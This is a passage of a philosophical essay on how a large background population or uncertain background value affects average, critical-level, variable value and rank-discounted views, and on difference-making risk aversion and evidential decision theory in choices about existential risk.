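A large background also weakens one of the main reasons for adopting an average view, to avoid preferring a huge population of barely worthwhile lives to a smaller one of excellent lives. If the background's average is zero, an average utilitarian may have to prefer adding the huge population, an implication Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition. They also imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who want the average utilitarians in ours to act like them. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send proof to the average utilitarians, who would then face a background average near zero and choose much as total utilitarians do.

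One response is to average over fewer people. Grill defends averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. If the 10^17 future people in the example live in ten million generations, they add ten million to this sum, so survival is better even without a background population. But Tarsney and colleagues' objection about irrelevant lives still applies to this view.

### Agreeing about which is better, and by how much

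As the background grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with the critical-level view about the order of options, which Tarsney and Thomas call ordinal convergence, and about the relative sizes of the differences between options, which they call cardinal convergence. Cardinal convergence can require a much larger background, so the two views can rank options in the same order while still disagreeing about how much better one is than another.

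We can calculate how much larger by asking what sure gain for the present generation would be as good as securing the future. Suppose the present generation is small compared with the background. Without the future, a gain of s units of welfare raises the world's average by about s/|Z|. Adding |F| future people with an average of f raises it by |F|(f − c)/(|F| + |Z|). The two improvements are equal when

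s = (f − c) × |F||Z|/(|F| + |Z|).

A critical-level utilitarian values the future at (f − c) × |F|, so if f is 1 and c is 0, a future of 10^17 people is worth 10^17 units. For an average utilitarian, the same future is worth only about 10^13 units if the background population is 10^13, half the critical-level value if it is 10^17, and 99.9% of that value if it is 10^20.

So the background population has to be larger than the present generation for the two views to rank survival the same way, but larger than the whole future population for them to agree on how much survival matters. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, the animals that have lived on Earth are easily numerous enough for the first but far too few for the second.

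The answer also depends on whether we ask how much present people should sacrifice to secure the future or how much they must gain to justify giving it up, as Tarsney and Thomas show in a 2020 version of their paper. Suppose there is no background, and the future would hold 10^17 people at welfare 2. If the present ten billion people would have a welfare of 1.5 in the world where they go extinct, an average utilitarian would accept a loss of five million units for each of them to secure the future. They would be such a tiny part of the resulting population that even terrible lives would hardly lower its average. But if they would have a welfare of 1 in the world where humanity survives, the average utilitarian would give up the entire future to raise each of them by slightly more than one unit. With a background of 10^20 people at an average welfare of zero, the two limits are almost the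 same, at about 20 million units per person.

### How much to sacrifice for a lower risk of catastrophe

How much better one outcome is than another matters most when outcomes are uncertain. When a risk is slightly reduced, the catastrophe may still happen, the reduction may prevent it, or it may be one that would not have happened even without the reduction. An agent who maximizes expected value has to weigh the gains and losses in all three cases against one another, so knowing which outcomes are better isn't enough.

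Tarsney and Thomas apply this to existential catastrophe, which they define as an event that drastically reduces the future population. The present generation has size |C| and average welfare w. The catastrophe has probability p, and only if it doesn't happen will there be a future population, with size |F| and average welfare f. The present generation can accept a small loss of average welfare, δw, to lower the probability of catastrophe by a small amount, δp. The ratio δw/δp at which this trade makes things neither better nor worse measures how important it is to avoid the catastrophe.

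For a critical-level utilitarian, the ratio is |F|(f − c)/|C|, which grows in proportion to the future population. For someone who maximizes expected average welfare, it is

δw/δp = |F| × [|Z|(f − c) + |C|(f − w)] / (|C| × [|Z| + |C| + p|F|]).

This simplifies if the three populations differ greatly in size:

- With a background much smaller than the present generation, the ratio is about (f − w)/p. The size of the future drops out, and lowering the risk is worth a sacrifice only if future people would be better off than present people.
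- With a background much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future, it is about (|Z|/|C|) × (f − c)/p. Catastrophe can now be extremely important, but its importance depends on the size of the background and not on the size of the future. Future people need only be better off than the background.
- With a background much larger than the future, it is about (|F|/|C|) × (f − c), exactly as on the critical-level view.

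Tarsney and Thomas then give a numerical example. The present generation has ten billion people at welfare 1, and the future would have 10^17 at welfare 2. The background population has an average welfare of zero, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. They consider background populations of 10^13, their weighted estimate for past mammals, and 10^20, which could represent past vertebrates or a thousand civilizations as large as our future. The last column of the table is an additional calculation.

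| View | Background | δw/δp | Reduction in risk worth 2% of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Average | 10^13 | 4,001 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average | 10^20 | 19,990,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level | any | 20,000,000 | 1 in a billion |

Even with the smaller background, catastrophe matters 2,000 times as much to an average utilitarian as it would with no background. It still matters 1/5,000 as much as it does on the critical-level view, although both views favour survival.

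### Tiny chances of a vast future

The middle case also limits what a tiny chance of an enormous future can justify. Suppose the background holds 10^17 beings with average welfare of zero, and the possible future would hold far more beings, with average welfare of 1. We can either give ten billion people one unit of welfare each for certain, or take a small chance of securing that future, which would otherwise be lost.

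The sure gain of 10^10 units raises the world's average by 10^−7. Securing the future raises the average by almost 1, so a chance p of securing it raises the expected average by almost p. The sure gain is better when p is below about 10^−7, whether the future would hold 10^30 or 10^52 people.

An agent who adds up value can face a similar limit. If the background's total value has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^17 units, the long shot dominates the same sure gain when p is above 10^−7. When p is lower, an agent who respects dominance may choose either option, but an agent who maximizes expected average welfare has to take the sure gain.

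The limits for an agent who adds up value and for an average utilitarian also depend on different facts about the background. If we know that there are 10^17 other beings and exactly how well they live, their total value has no spread, so dominance leaves the agent who adds up value free to be cautious, but the average utilitarian's limit is still 10^−7. If we instead think the background's average welfare, c, is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.5, the average utilitarian's limit is the same as if c were known to be zero, because expected average welfare depends on c only through its mean when the background's size is fixed.

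Simple animals can also count for more in an average than in a total. Past vertebrates gave a spread of only about 10^19 human lives, but on the average view all 5 × 10^20 of them count.

Uncertainty about the size of the background matters because, for an extremely large future, the threshold is proportional to the average of 1/|Z|, so small possible backgrounds have the most influence. If there is a 1% chance that the background holds only 10^11 beings instead of 10^17, the threshold rises from 10^−7 to about one in 1,000. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* bases its argument on the same arithmetic.

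Another troubling consequence of maximizing expected average welfare is that it can require a choice that is against the interests of everyone it affects. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, prove this without comparing expectations for people who might never exist. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann is one of ten people or one of 1,000. We can do something that gives Ann one unit of welfare if the population is small but takes away ten if it is large. Ann loses 4.5 units in expectation and nobody else is affected. But expected average welfare rises by 0.045, because Ann's gain is divided by ten and her loss by 1,000.

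Average utilitarians could instead follow Thomas's rule and divide expected total welfare by expected population. Tarsney and Thomas find that the importance of catastrophe would still depend on population sizes in the same three ways. However, this rule removes the limit on how much tiny chances of a huge future can count. In the example, a chance p of |F| future people adds p|F| to both expected welfare and expected population. That chance is better than the sure gain once p|F| exceeds about 10^10, as it would be for a total utilitarian. If the future could hold 10^30 people, a chance of about 10^−20 is enough.

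### Why variable value views have no general threshold

Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable value views also converge with critical-level utilitarianism, but they can't say how large a background this takes in general, because the function of population size that such a view uses could stay almost linear up to any number. Until the function curves, the view behaves like total utilitarianism.

We can see this by multiplying average welfare by n/(n + K), where n is the size of the whole population and K is a constant. The result is total welfare divided by n + K. This is the same as average welfare in a world with K extra beings at welfare zero. With a real background of size |Z| and average c, the critical level is therefore

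c|Z|/(|Z| + K).

Variable value views resemble total utilitarianism when the population is much smaller than some size K, and average utilitarianism when it is much larger. On such a view, adding people is an improvement only if their welfare is above a threshold. That threshold is near zero when the background population is much smaller than K, and near the background's average welfare, c, when it is much larger. Suppose K is 10^30, the background holds 10^20 beings with an average welfare of 1.5, and future people would have a welfare of 1. An average utilitarian would oppose adding the future people because they would lower the average, while someone with the variable value view would favor adding them almost as strongly as a total utilitarian would.

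Theorem 1's threshold still applies to simple variable value views when total utilitarianism and the critical-level view favour the same option. Both favour survival in the first illustration, so simple variable value views do too once the background exceeds about 10^10. For Hurka's more general version, which also transforms average welfare before multiplying, the threshold isn't guaranteed to apply even when total utilitarianism and the critical-level view agree.

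### A view that never becomes additive

Tarsney and Thomas find similar convergence for many views that value equality. The exception is geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and multiplies the kth person's welfare by β^k, where β is between 0 and 1. The higher a person ranks, the less their welfare counts.

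Geometric weights keep shrinking towards zero. Each background being who ranks between two people we can affect reduces the better-off person's weight relative to the other's, and this relative weight can become arbitrarily small. If the weights instead levelled off above zero, a large background would make the view agree with total utilitarianism, at least when nobody we could add is worse off than everyone in the background.

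In Tarsney and Thomas's example, N people in the background have a welfare of 100. We can add two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. The first option is better by

β − β² − 900β^(N + 2).

The last term approaches zero as N grows, so eventually a loss of one unit for the worst-off person outweighs a gain of 901 units for the other person. If β is 0.99, this happens once the background has about 1,135 people.

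As the background grows, this view approaches critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worse off and sets the critical level at the highest welfare anyone in the background has. Adding one excellent life just below that level can then make the world worse, no matter how many even better lives are added above it. Tarsney and Thomas call a version of this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy to us". On such a view, a future of 10^17 wonderful lives could make the world worse because one of those people was slightly less well off than the happiest alien.

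## Which value counts as background

In the results so far, the agent counts all the value in the world, including lives that ended millions of years ago and civilizations that nothing from Earth will ever reach. Tarsney calls this a "grand world" framing of a decision, in contrast to a "small world" framing. An agent could instead count only what lies in our future, or only the difference we make. It could also treat the outcomes of similar choices on distant planets as part of its own choice. Which value counts as background can determine whether the civilization's gamble is small.

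### Only our future

An agent might count only the value in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal leaving here now could reach. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction. It would explain why the welfare of ancient humans seems irrelevant to what we should do today, and we would not have to guess about life beyond our reach.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom considers a similar idea as a way to cope with an infinite universe, whose total value no finite act can change. On this "causal approach", we evaluate only the changes we cause. Bostrom points out that we would then be obliged to help people even when certain that doing so wouldn't change the world's total value.

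In the civilization's choice, a causal domain restriction excludes the Earth's past animals and everything outside the accessible universe from the background. If nobody else lives in the accessible universe, hardly any background is left. The safe course then again guarantees half of the best possible total. An agent who maximizes the expected square root of the total takes the gamble only if its chance of success is above 0.71.

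Other civilizations within reach would still count. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, no civilization controls more than 30 million of the 20 billion accessible galaxies, so there would be more than 600 others. If each independently had an even chance of being worth *a* or nothing, their total value would have a standard deviation of about 13 times our stake and an interquartile range of about 17 times. An agent who ignores extremely improbable levels would have to take the gamble if its chance of success was above about 0.56.

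The restriction matters most if civilizations are too rare for the accessible universe to contain another, but common enough for the whole universe to contain many. For example, if they arise once in every 1,000 regions the size of ours, we are almost certainly alone in the accessible universe, while a universe of 68,000 regions holds about 68 civilizations. But our uncertainty about how often life begins extends far beyond the rates at which the restriction matters most. With the distributions of Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that no other civilization counts is about a third, and the restriction would raise it by only a few percentage points.

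Tarsney and Thomas give three replies to people who combine the restriction with an average-based view. One is that the restriction abandons the aim of making the world better. Suppose everyone else in our future light cone has an average welfare of 0, while the universe as a whole has an average of 2. Adding people at welfare 1 would then improve the light cone but make the world worse, and it is hard to see why improving the light cone should count in favour of adding them.

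Leaving out the background is harmless for an agent who adds up value and knows what its options will lead to, because everything outside the light cone adds the same amount to each outcome. It is also harmless for a risk-neutral agent under uncertainty. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending risk-neutral totalism to an infinite universe let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. But a cautious agent who leaves out the background may refuse a gamble that makes the world as a whole more likely to reach any given level of total value.

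Tarsney and Thomas also show that the restriction can bring people with identical values into conflict. In their example, A and B both want to maximize average welfare in their own future light cones. A first creates either one person at welfare 0, who will die before B chooses, or one person at welfare −1, who will live after B chooses. B then creates either three people at welfare 5 or one person at welfare 6.

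| | B creates three people at 5 | B creates one person at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A creates the person at 0 | 3.75 for A, 5 for B | 3 for A, 6 for B |
| A creates the person at −1 | 3.5 for both | 2.5 for both |

If A creates the person at 0, B will ignore that person and create one person at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B will create three people to dilute the bad life, which gives A an average of 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1, although both A and B would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

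A cautious agent who adds up value can have the same problem. Suppose A and B both give value below zero ten times the weight of value above zero. B's future will contain 10 units of value, and B can take a bet with an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10. B accepts, since neither result takes its future below zero and the average is 11. But A also counts 10 units of suffering that will happen before B chooses, so if B loses, A's total will be −10. To prevent this, A destroys one unit of value in B's future. Losing the bet would now take B below zero, so B declines it. Both A and B consider this outcome worse than one in which A destroys nothing and B declines. If both had counted all of history, they would have agreed about the bet from the start.

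The last reply is that the future light cone itself contains a large background. Tarsney and Thomas define the background population as the number of beings at each welfare level who will exist whichever option we choose, even if our choice affects which beings they are. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live over the next century, so the background includes at least 10^12 mammals, or 10^14 vertebrates.

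This works better for ordinary choices than for existential ones, even assuming that human extinction would not affect wild animals. In the earlier example with 10^17 future people, a background of 10^12 mammals makes avoiding catastrophe about 200 times as important to an average utilitarian as it would be without one, but still only about 1/50,000 as important as it is on the critical-level view. For an agent who adds up value, uncertainty about the lives of 10^14 vertebrates gives a spread of about 2 × 10^12 human lives, on the assumptions used earlier for past animals, which is far too narrow to make even an Earth-bound future a small stake.

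### Only the difference we make

People often judge a risk without considering the other risks they face, which economists call narrow framing. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* cites a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million. In the survey, 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, although their investments probably rise or fall by much more than that every day.

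*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern among people who want to do good. The paper measures the difference someone makes by how much better the outcome is than if they had done nothing. Someone who is risk-averse about this difference may fund global health rather than reduce extinction risk, because money spent on extinction risk will almost certainly achieve nothing. Risk aversion about the total value of the world needn't favour global health, and could even strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

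Suppose a donor values saving lives by the square root of the number they save, and can either save 100 lives or lower the risk of losing a future of 10^17 lives by one in a billion. Saving the 100 lives has a weight of 10. Lowering the risk has an expected weight of only about 0.3, although it saves a million times as many lives in expectation. Learning more about the rest of the universe can't change this comparison, because background value cancels out of every difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that bounded values are linear in practice, but they acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to this donor.

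Greaves and colleagues object that a donor like this can prefer a stochastically dominated option. In their example, the value of the world depends on a coin toss and the agent's choice, where x is a small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The agent chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| The agent chooses B | 10 | 20 + x |

B dominates A. Both give an even chance of a world worth 10, but the other half of the time B gives slightly more than 20 and A gives exactly 20. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B makes no difference if the coin lands heads. An agent who applies a square root to the difference prefers A whenever x is below 20. (A footnote in the paper puts this limit at 2.5, which appears to be a slip.)

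A wide background has the same effect in the civilization's choice. When the background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of ten times the stake, the gamble dominates if its chance of success is above 0.512. A civilization that applies a square root to the difference it makes, compared with extinction, would refuse the gamble if that chance were below 0.71. It would therefore choose a dominated option whenever the chance was between 0.512 and 0.71.

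The answer also depends on what would happen if the civilization did nothing. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but a whole civilization may have no obvious default. Suppose an agent gives each unit of loss, relative to the default, as much weight as ten units of gain.

| What happens by default | Chance of success above which the agent prefers the gamble |
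|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% |
| The safe course | 91% |
| The gamble | 9% |

If the safe course is the default, this agent refuses a gamble with a 90% chance of success. But if the civilization is already developing the dangerous technology, the agent lets development continue even when it has an 85% chance of ending in extinction. Stopping development would probably save half of the future but might instead lose the other half, and the agent gives that possible loss ten times the weight of the gain. An agent who cares about total value has the same preference regardless of the default.

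People who are each cautious about the difference they personally make can also do worse by an aim they share. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives while causing a small harm, or take an even chance of saving four lives or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both gamble, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both are cautious about their own difference, they choose the safe option, which also saves four lives in total but causes two small harms that gambling would have avoided.

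With existential risks, the loss could be much larger. Suppose 1,000 donors can each fund one of 1,000 possible safeguards against extinction, and they know that exactly one will work. By funding all of them, they would be certain to save humanity's future. But if each donor values the difference it makes at no more than 50,000 lives, a one in 1,000 chance of success is worth at most 50 lives. Each would rather save 100 lives some other way, so together they save 100,000 people but lose humanity's future.

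Defenders of this kind of caution could say that they want meaningful lives and that a sacrifice gives them no meaning if it achieves nothing. Greaves and colleagues say that this wish isn't pure benevolence, though they don't claim it is immoral. They doubt that the wish makes sense for someone who hopes to find meaning through benevolence, since that person's caution would work against the good they want to do.

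Another defence is that we can estimate our effect far better than the total value of the universe. That is true, but the near-expected-value results apply because we are so unsure of the total.

A stronger defence is that considering the background can make an agent go against what it would choose if it knew more. Suppose an agent follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory and squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. At a 60% chance of success, this agent values the civilization's gamble at only 0.36*a*, less than the safe course's 0.5*a*. The agent would refuse the gamble after learning the value of the background, whatever it turned out to be. But before learning it, the agent must accept the gamble if the spread is more than about 1.7 times the stake, because the gamble then dominates.

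It does seem odd that ignorance about distant galaxies should reverse a choice that an agent would make whatever she learned about them. Wilkinson (2020) likewise objects in *In defence of fanaticism* that some alternatives to expected value let background uncertainty irrationally influence how we rank gambles. But this objection counts against the risk-weighted theory at least as much as against considering the background, since a risk-neutral agent would take the gamble both before and after learning the background's value.

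People could also be cautious about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues note that this would solve Rio and Renzo's problem, but ask why the group should include only the two of them rather than everyone. If the group is all of humanity, the same question arises about other civilizations. Suppose 68,000 civilizations each have the same choice, with independent gambles that succeed 60% of the time. Their combined total is 34,000*a* if they all play safe, and almost certainly within a few hundred *a* of 40,800*a* if they all gamble.

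### The same choice made elsewhere

No civilization can make distant civilizations gamble. But if they reason as we do, our choice may be evidence of what they will choose. The main dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is whether we should take this evidence into account.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is inside. Evidential decision theorists evaluate each choice using the probabilities they would have after learning they had made it, so they take only the opaque box, which then almost certainly contains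 the million.

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory leads to risk neutrality in moral choices. The universe probably contains a vast number of agents facing choices like ours, and our choice is evidence of what many of them choose. If their outcomes matter as much as ours and value adds up, an evidentialist should evaluate each option as though it were repeated many times. By the law of large numbers, the option with the higher expected value is then almost certain to produce more value.

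Some philosophers think our desires already provide all of this evidence, so the choice itself adds none. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also resemble us in how they act on their desires, and that we learn how we act on ours only by choosing.

This differs from the ordinary long-run argument, which treats each decision as one in a very long sequence made by the same agent (Wilkinson, *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*). Extinction would end that sequence, but it wouldn't prevent civilizations elsewhere from making the same choice, so the evidential version could still apply to a civilization that can gamble only once.

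For example, a civilization that applies a square root to total value and is choosing alone takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 71%. If two civilizations are certain to choose alike and their gambles are independent, the threshold falls to 61%. With ten it is about 51%, and with 100 it is barely above 50%. The stake grows with the number of civilizations because our decision settles the choice for every correlated one, so with 68,000 of them the stake is 68,000*a*. The civilization becomes almost risk-neutral because the combined result is so predictable, not because the stake is small compared with a background.

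This greater stake could matter even to someone who finds causal decision theory more convincing. MacAskill et al. (2021) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should generally follow evidential decision theory, because correlated agents raise the stakes if that theory is true.

With a finite number of agents, Wilkinson finds that some forms of caution remain. For instance, repetition doesn't affect the agent with the exponential value function. If K is a tenth of *a*, that agent requires a 99.3% chance of success even when a million civilizations gamble.

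If infinitely many agents choose alike, even this exception disappears. To compare infinite worlds, Wilkinson uses a principle called Expansionism. It ranks one world above another if, for every starting point, the sum of the differences in value within some distance of that point eventually becomes and stays positive as the distance grows. When infinitely many civilizations take independent gambles with a 60% chance of success, each gains an average of 0.1*a* over the safe course. The world in which they gamble is then better with probability 1, so any agent who respects even a very weak dominance principle must prefer it.

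We can't be sure that the universe is infinite, but Wilkinson thinks that even a one in 1,000 chance of infinitely many correlated agents is enough for the argument to work. An agent could resist it only by refusing to give up a finite gain for that chance of an infinite one, which Wilkinson thinks would have bizarre consequences in other cases. This argument therefore depends on infinite worlds, which have no effect on the choice under Tarsney's approach.

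Wilkinson's premises are harder to defend for existential choices than for everyday ones. Many people get the chance to rescue a stranger, but a civilization may face a choice about its whole future only once. If so, in a finite universe the choice arises at most as many times as there are civilizations that reach this point. If we are alone, it arises only once, and the argument gives a cautious agent no reason to gamble.

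The possibility that we are alone matters less here than it did for dominance. Suppose there is a one in three chance that we are alone, and otherwise 68,000 civilizations make the same choice as we do. The agent with the square root function then takes the gamble once its chance of success is just over 50%, because so much more is at stake in the crowded universe. The possibility that we are alone would matter more under a function with a low upper bound.

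The argument also requires that more of the other agents tend to choose as we do than tend to choose the opposite. Wilkinson supports this by induction from the people we know, who often think as we do. We have no such experience with other civilizations, and a choice that emerges from a civilization's politics may be weaker evidence about what aliens choose than one person's decision is about another's. An infinite universe would help the argument, because it would probably contain infinitely many near-copies of Earth.

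A more serious problem is that success elsewhere may depend on the same unknown facts as our own. Wilkinson allows for some dependence, as long as each option has bounded variance and outcomes farther away are less correlated with ours. Wilkinson considers bounded variance a safe assumption for "decisions with limited stakes". But if each civilization's future has the unlimited tails of Wilkinson's Aquila game, the variance is infinite, and averaging over more civilizations doesn't make the result more predictable.

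The second condition can fail even if every future has limited value. How hard it is to survive a dangerous technology may depend on laws of nature that are the same everywhere, so distance wouldn't weaken the correlation. Suppose the safe course guarantees a civilization half its potential, while the gamble has the same chance of success for every civilization, equally likely to be 10% or 100%. The gamble's overall chance of success is 55%, so it has the higher expected value. But if a large number of civilizations gamble, together they will keep either a tenth of their potential or all of it. The agent with the square root function gives the safe course about 71% of the weight of complete success and the gamble only about 66%, so it plays safe however many civilizations make the same choice.

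An infinite universe wouldn't change this. The world in which everyone gambled would have a 50% chance of being better and a 50% chance of being worse, so dominance alone couldn't settle the choice. Treating the other civilizations as background instead of as part of our choice doesn't avoid the problem, because the near-expected-value results also assume that our chance of success is independent of how well things go elsewhere.
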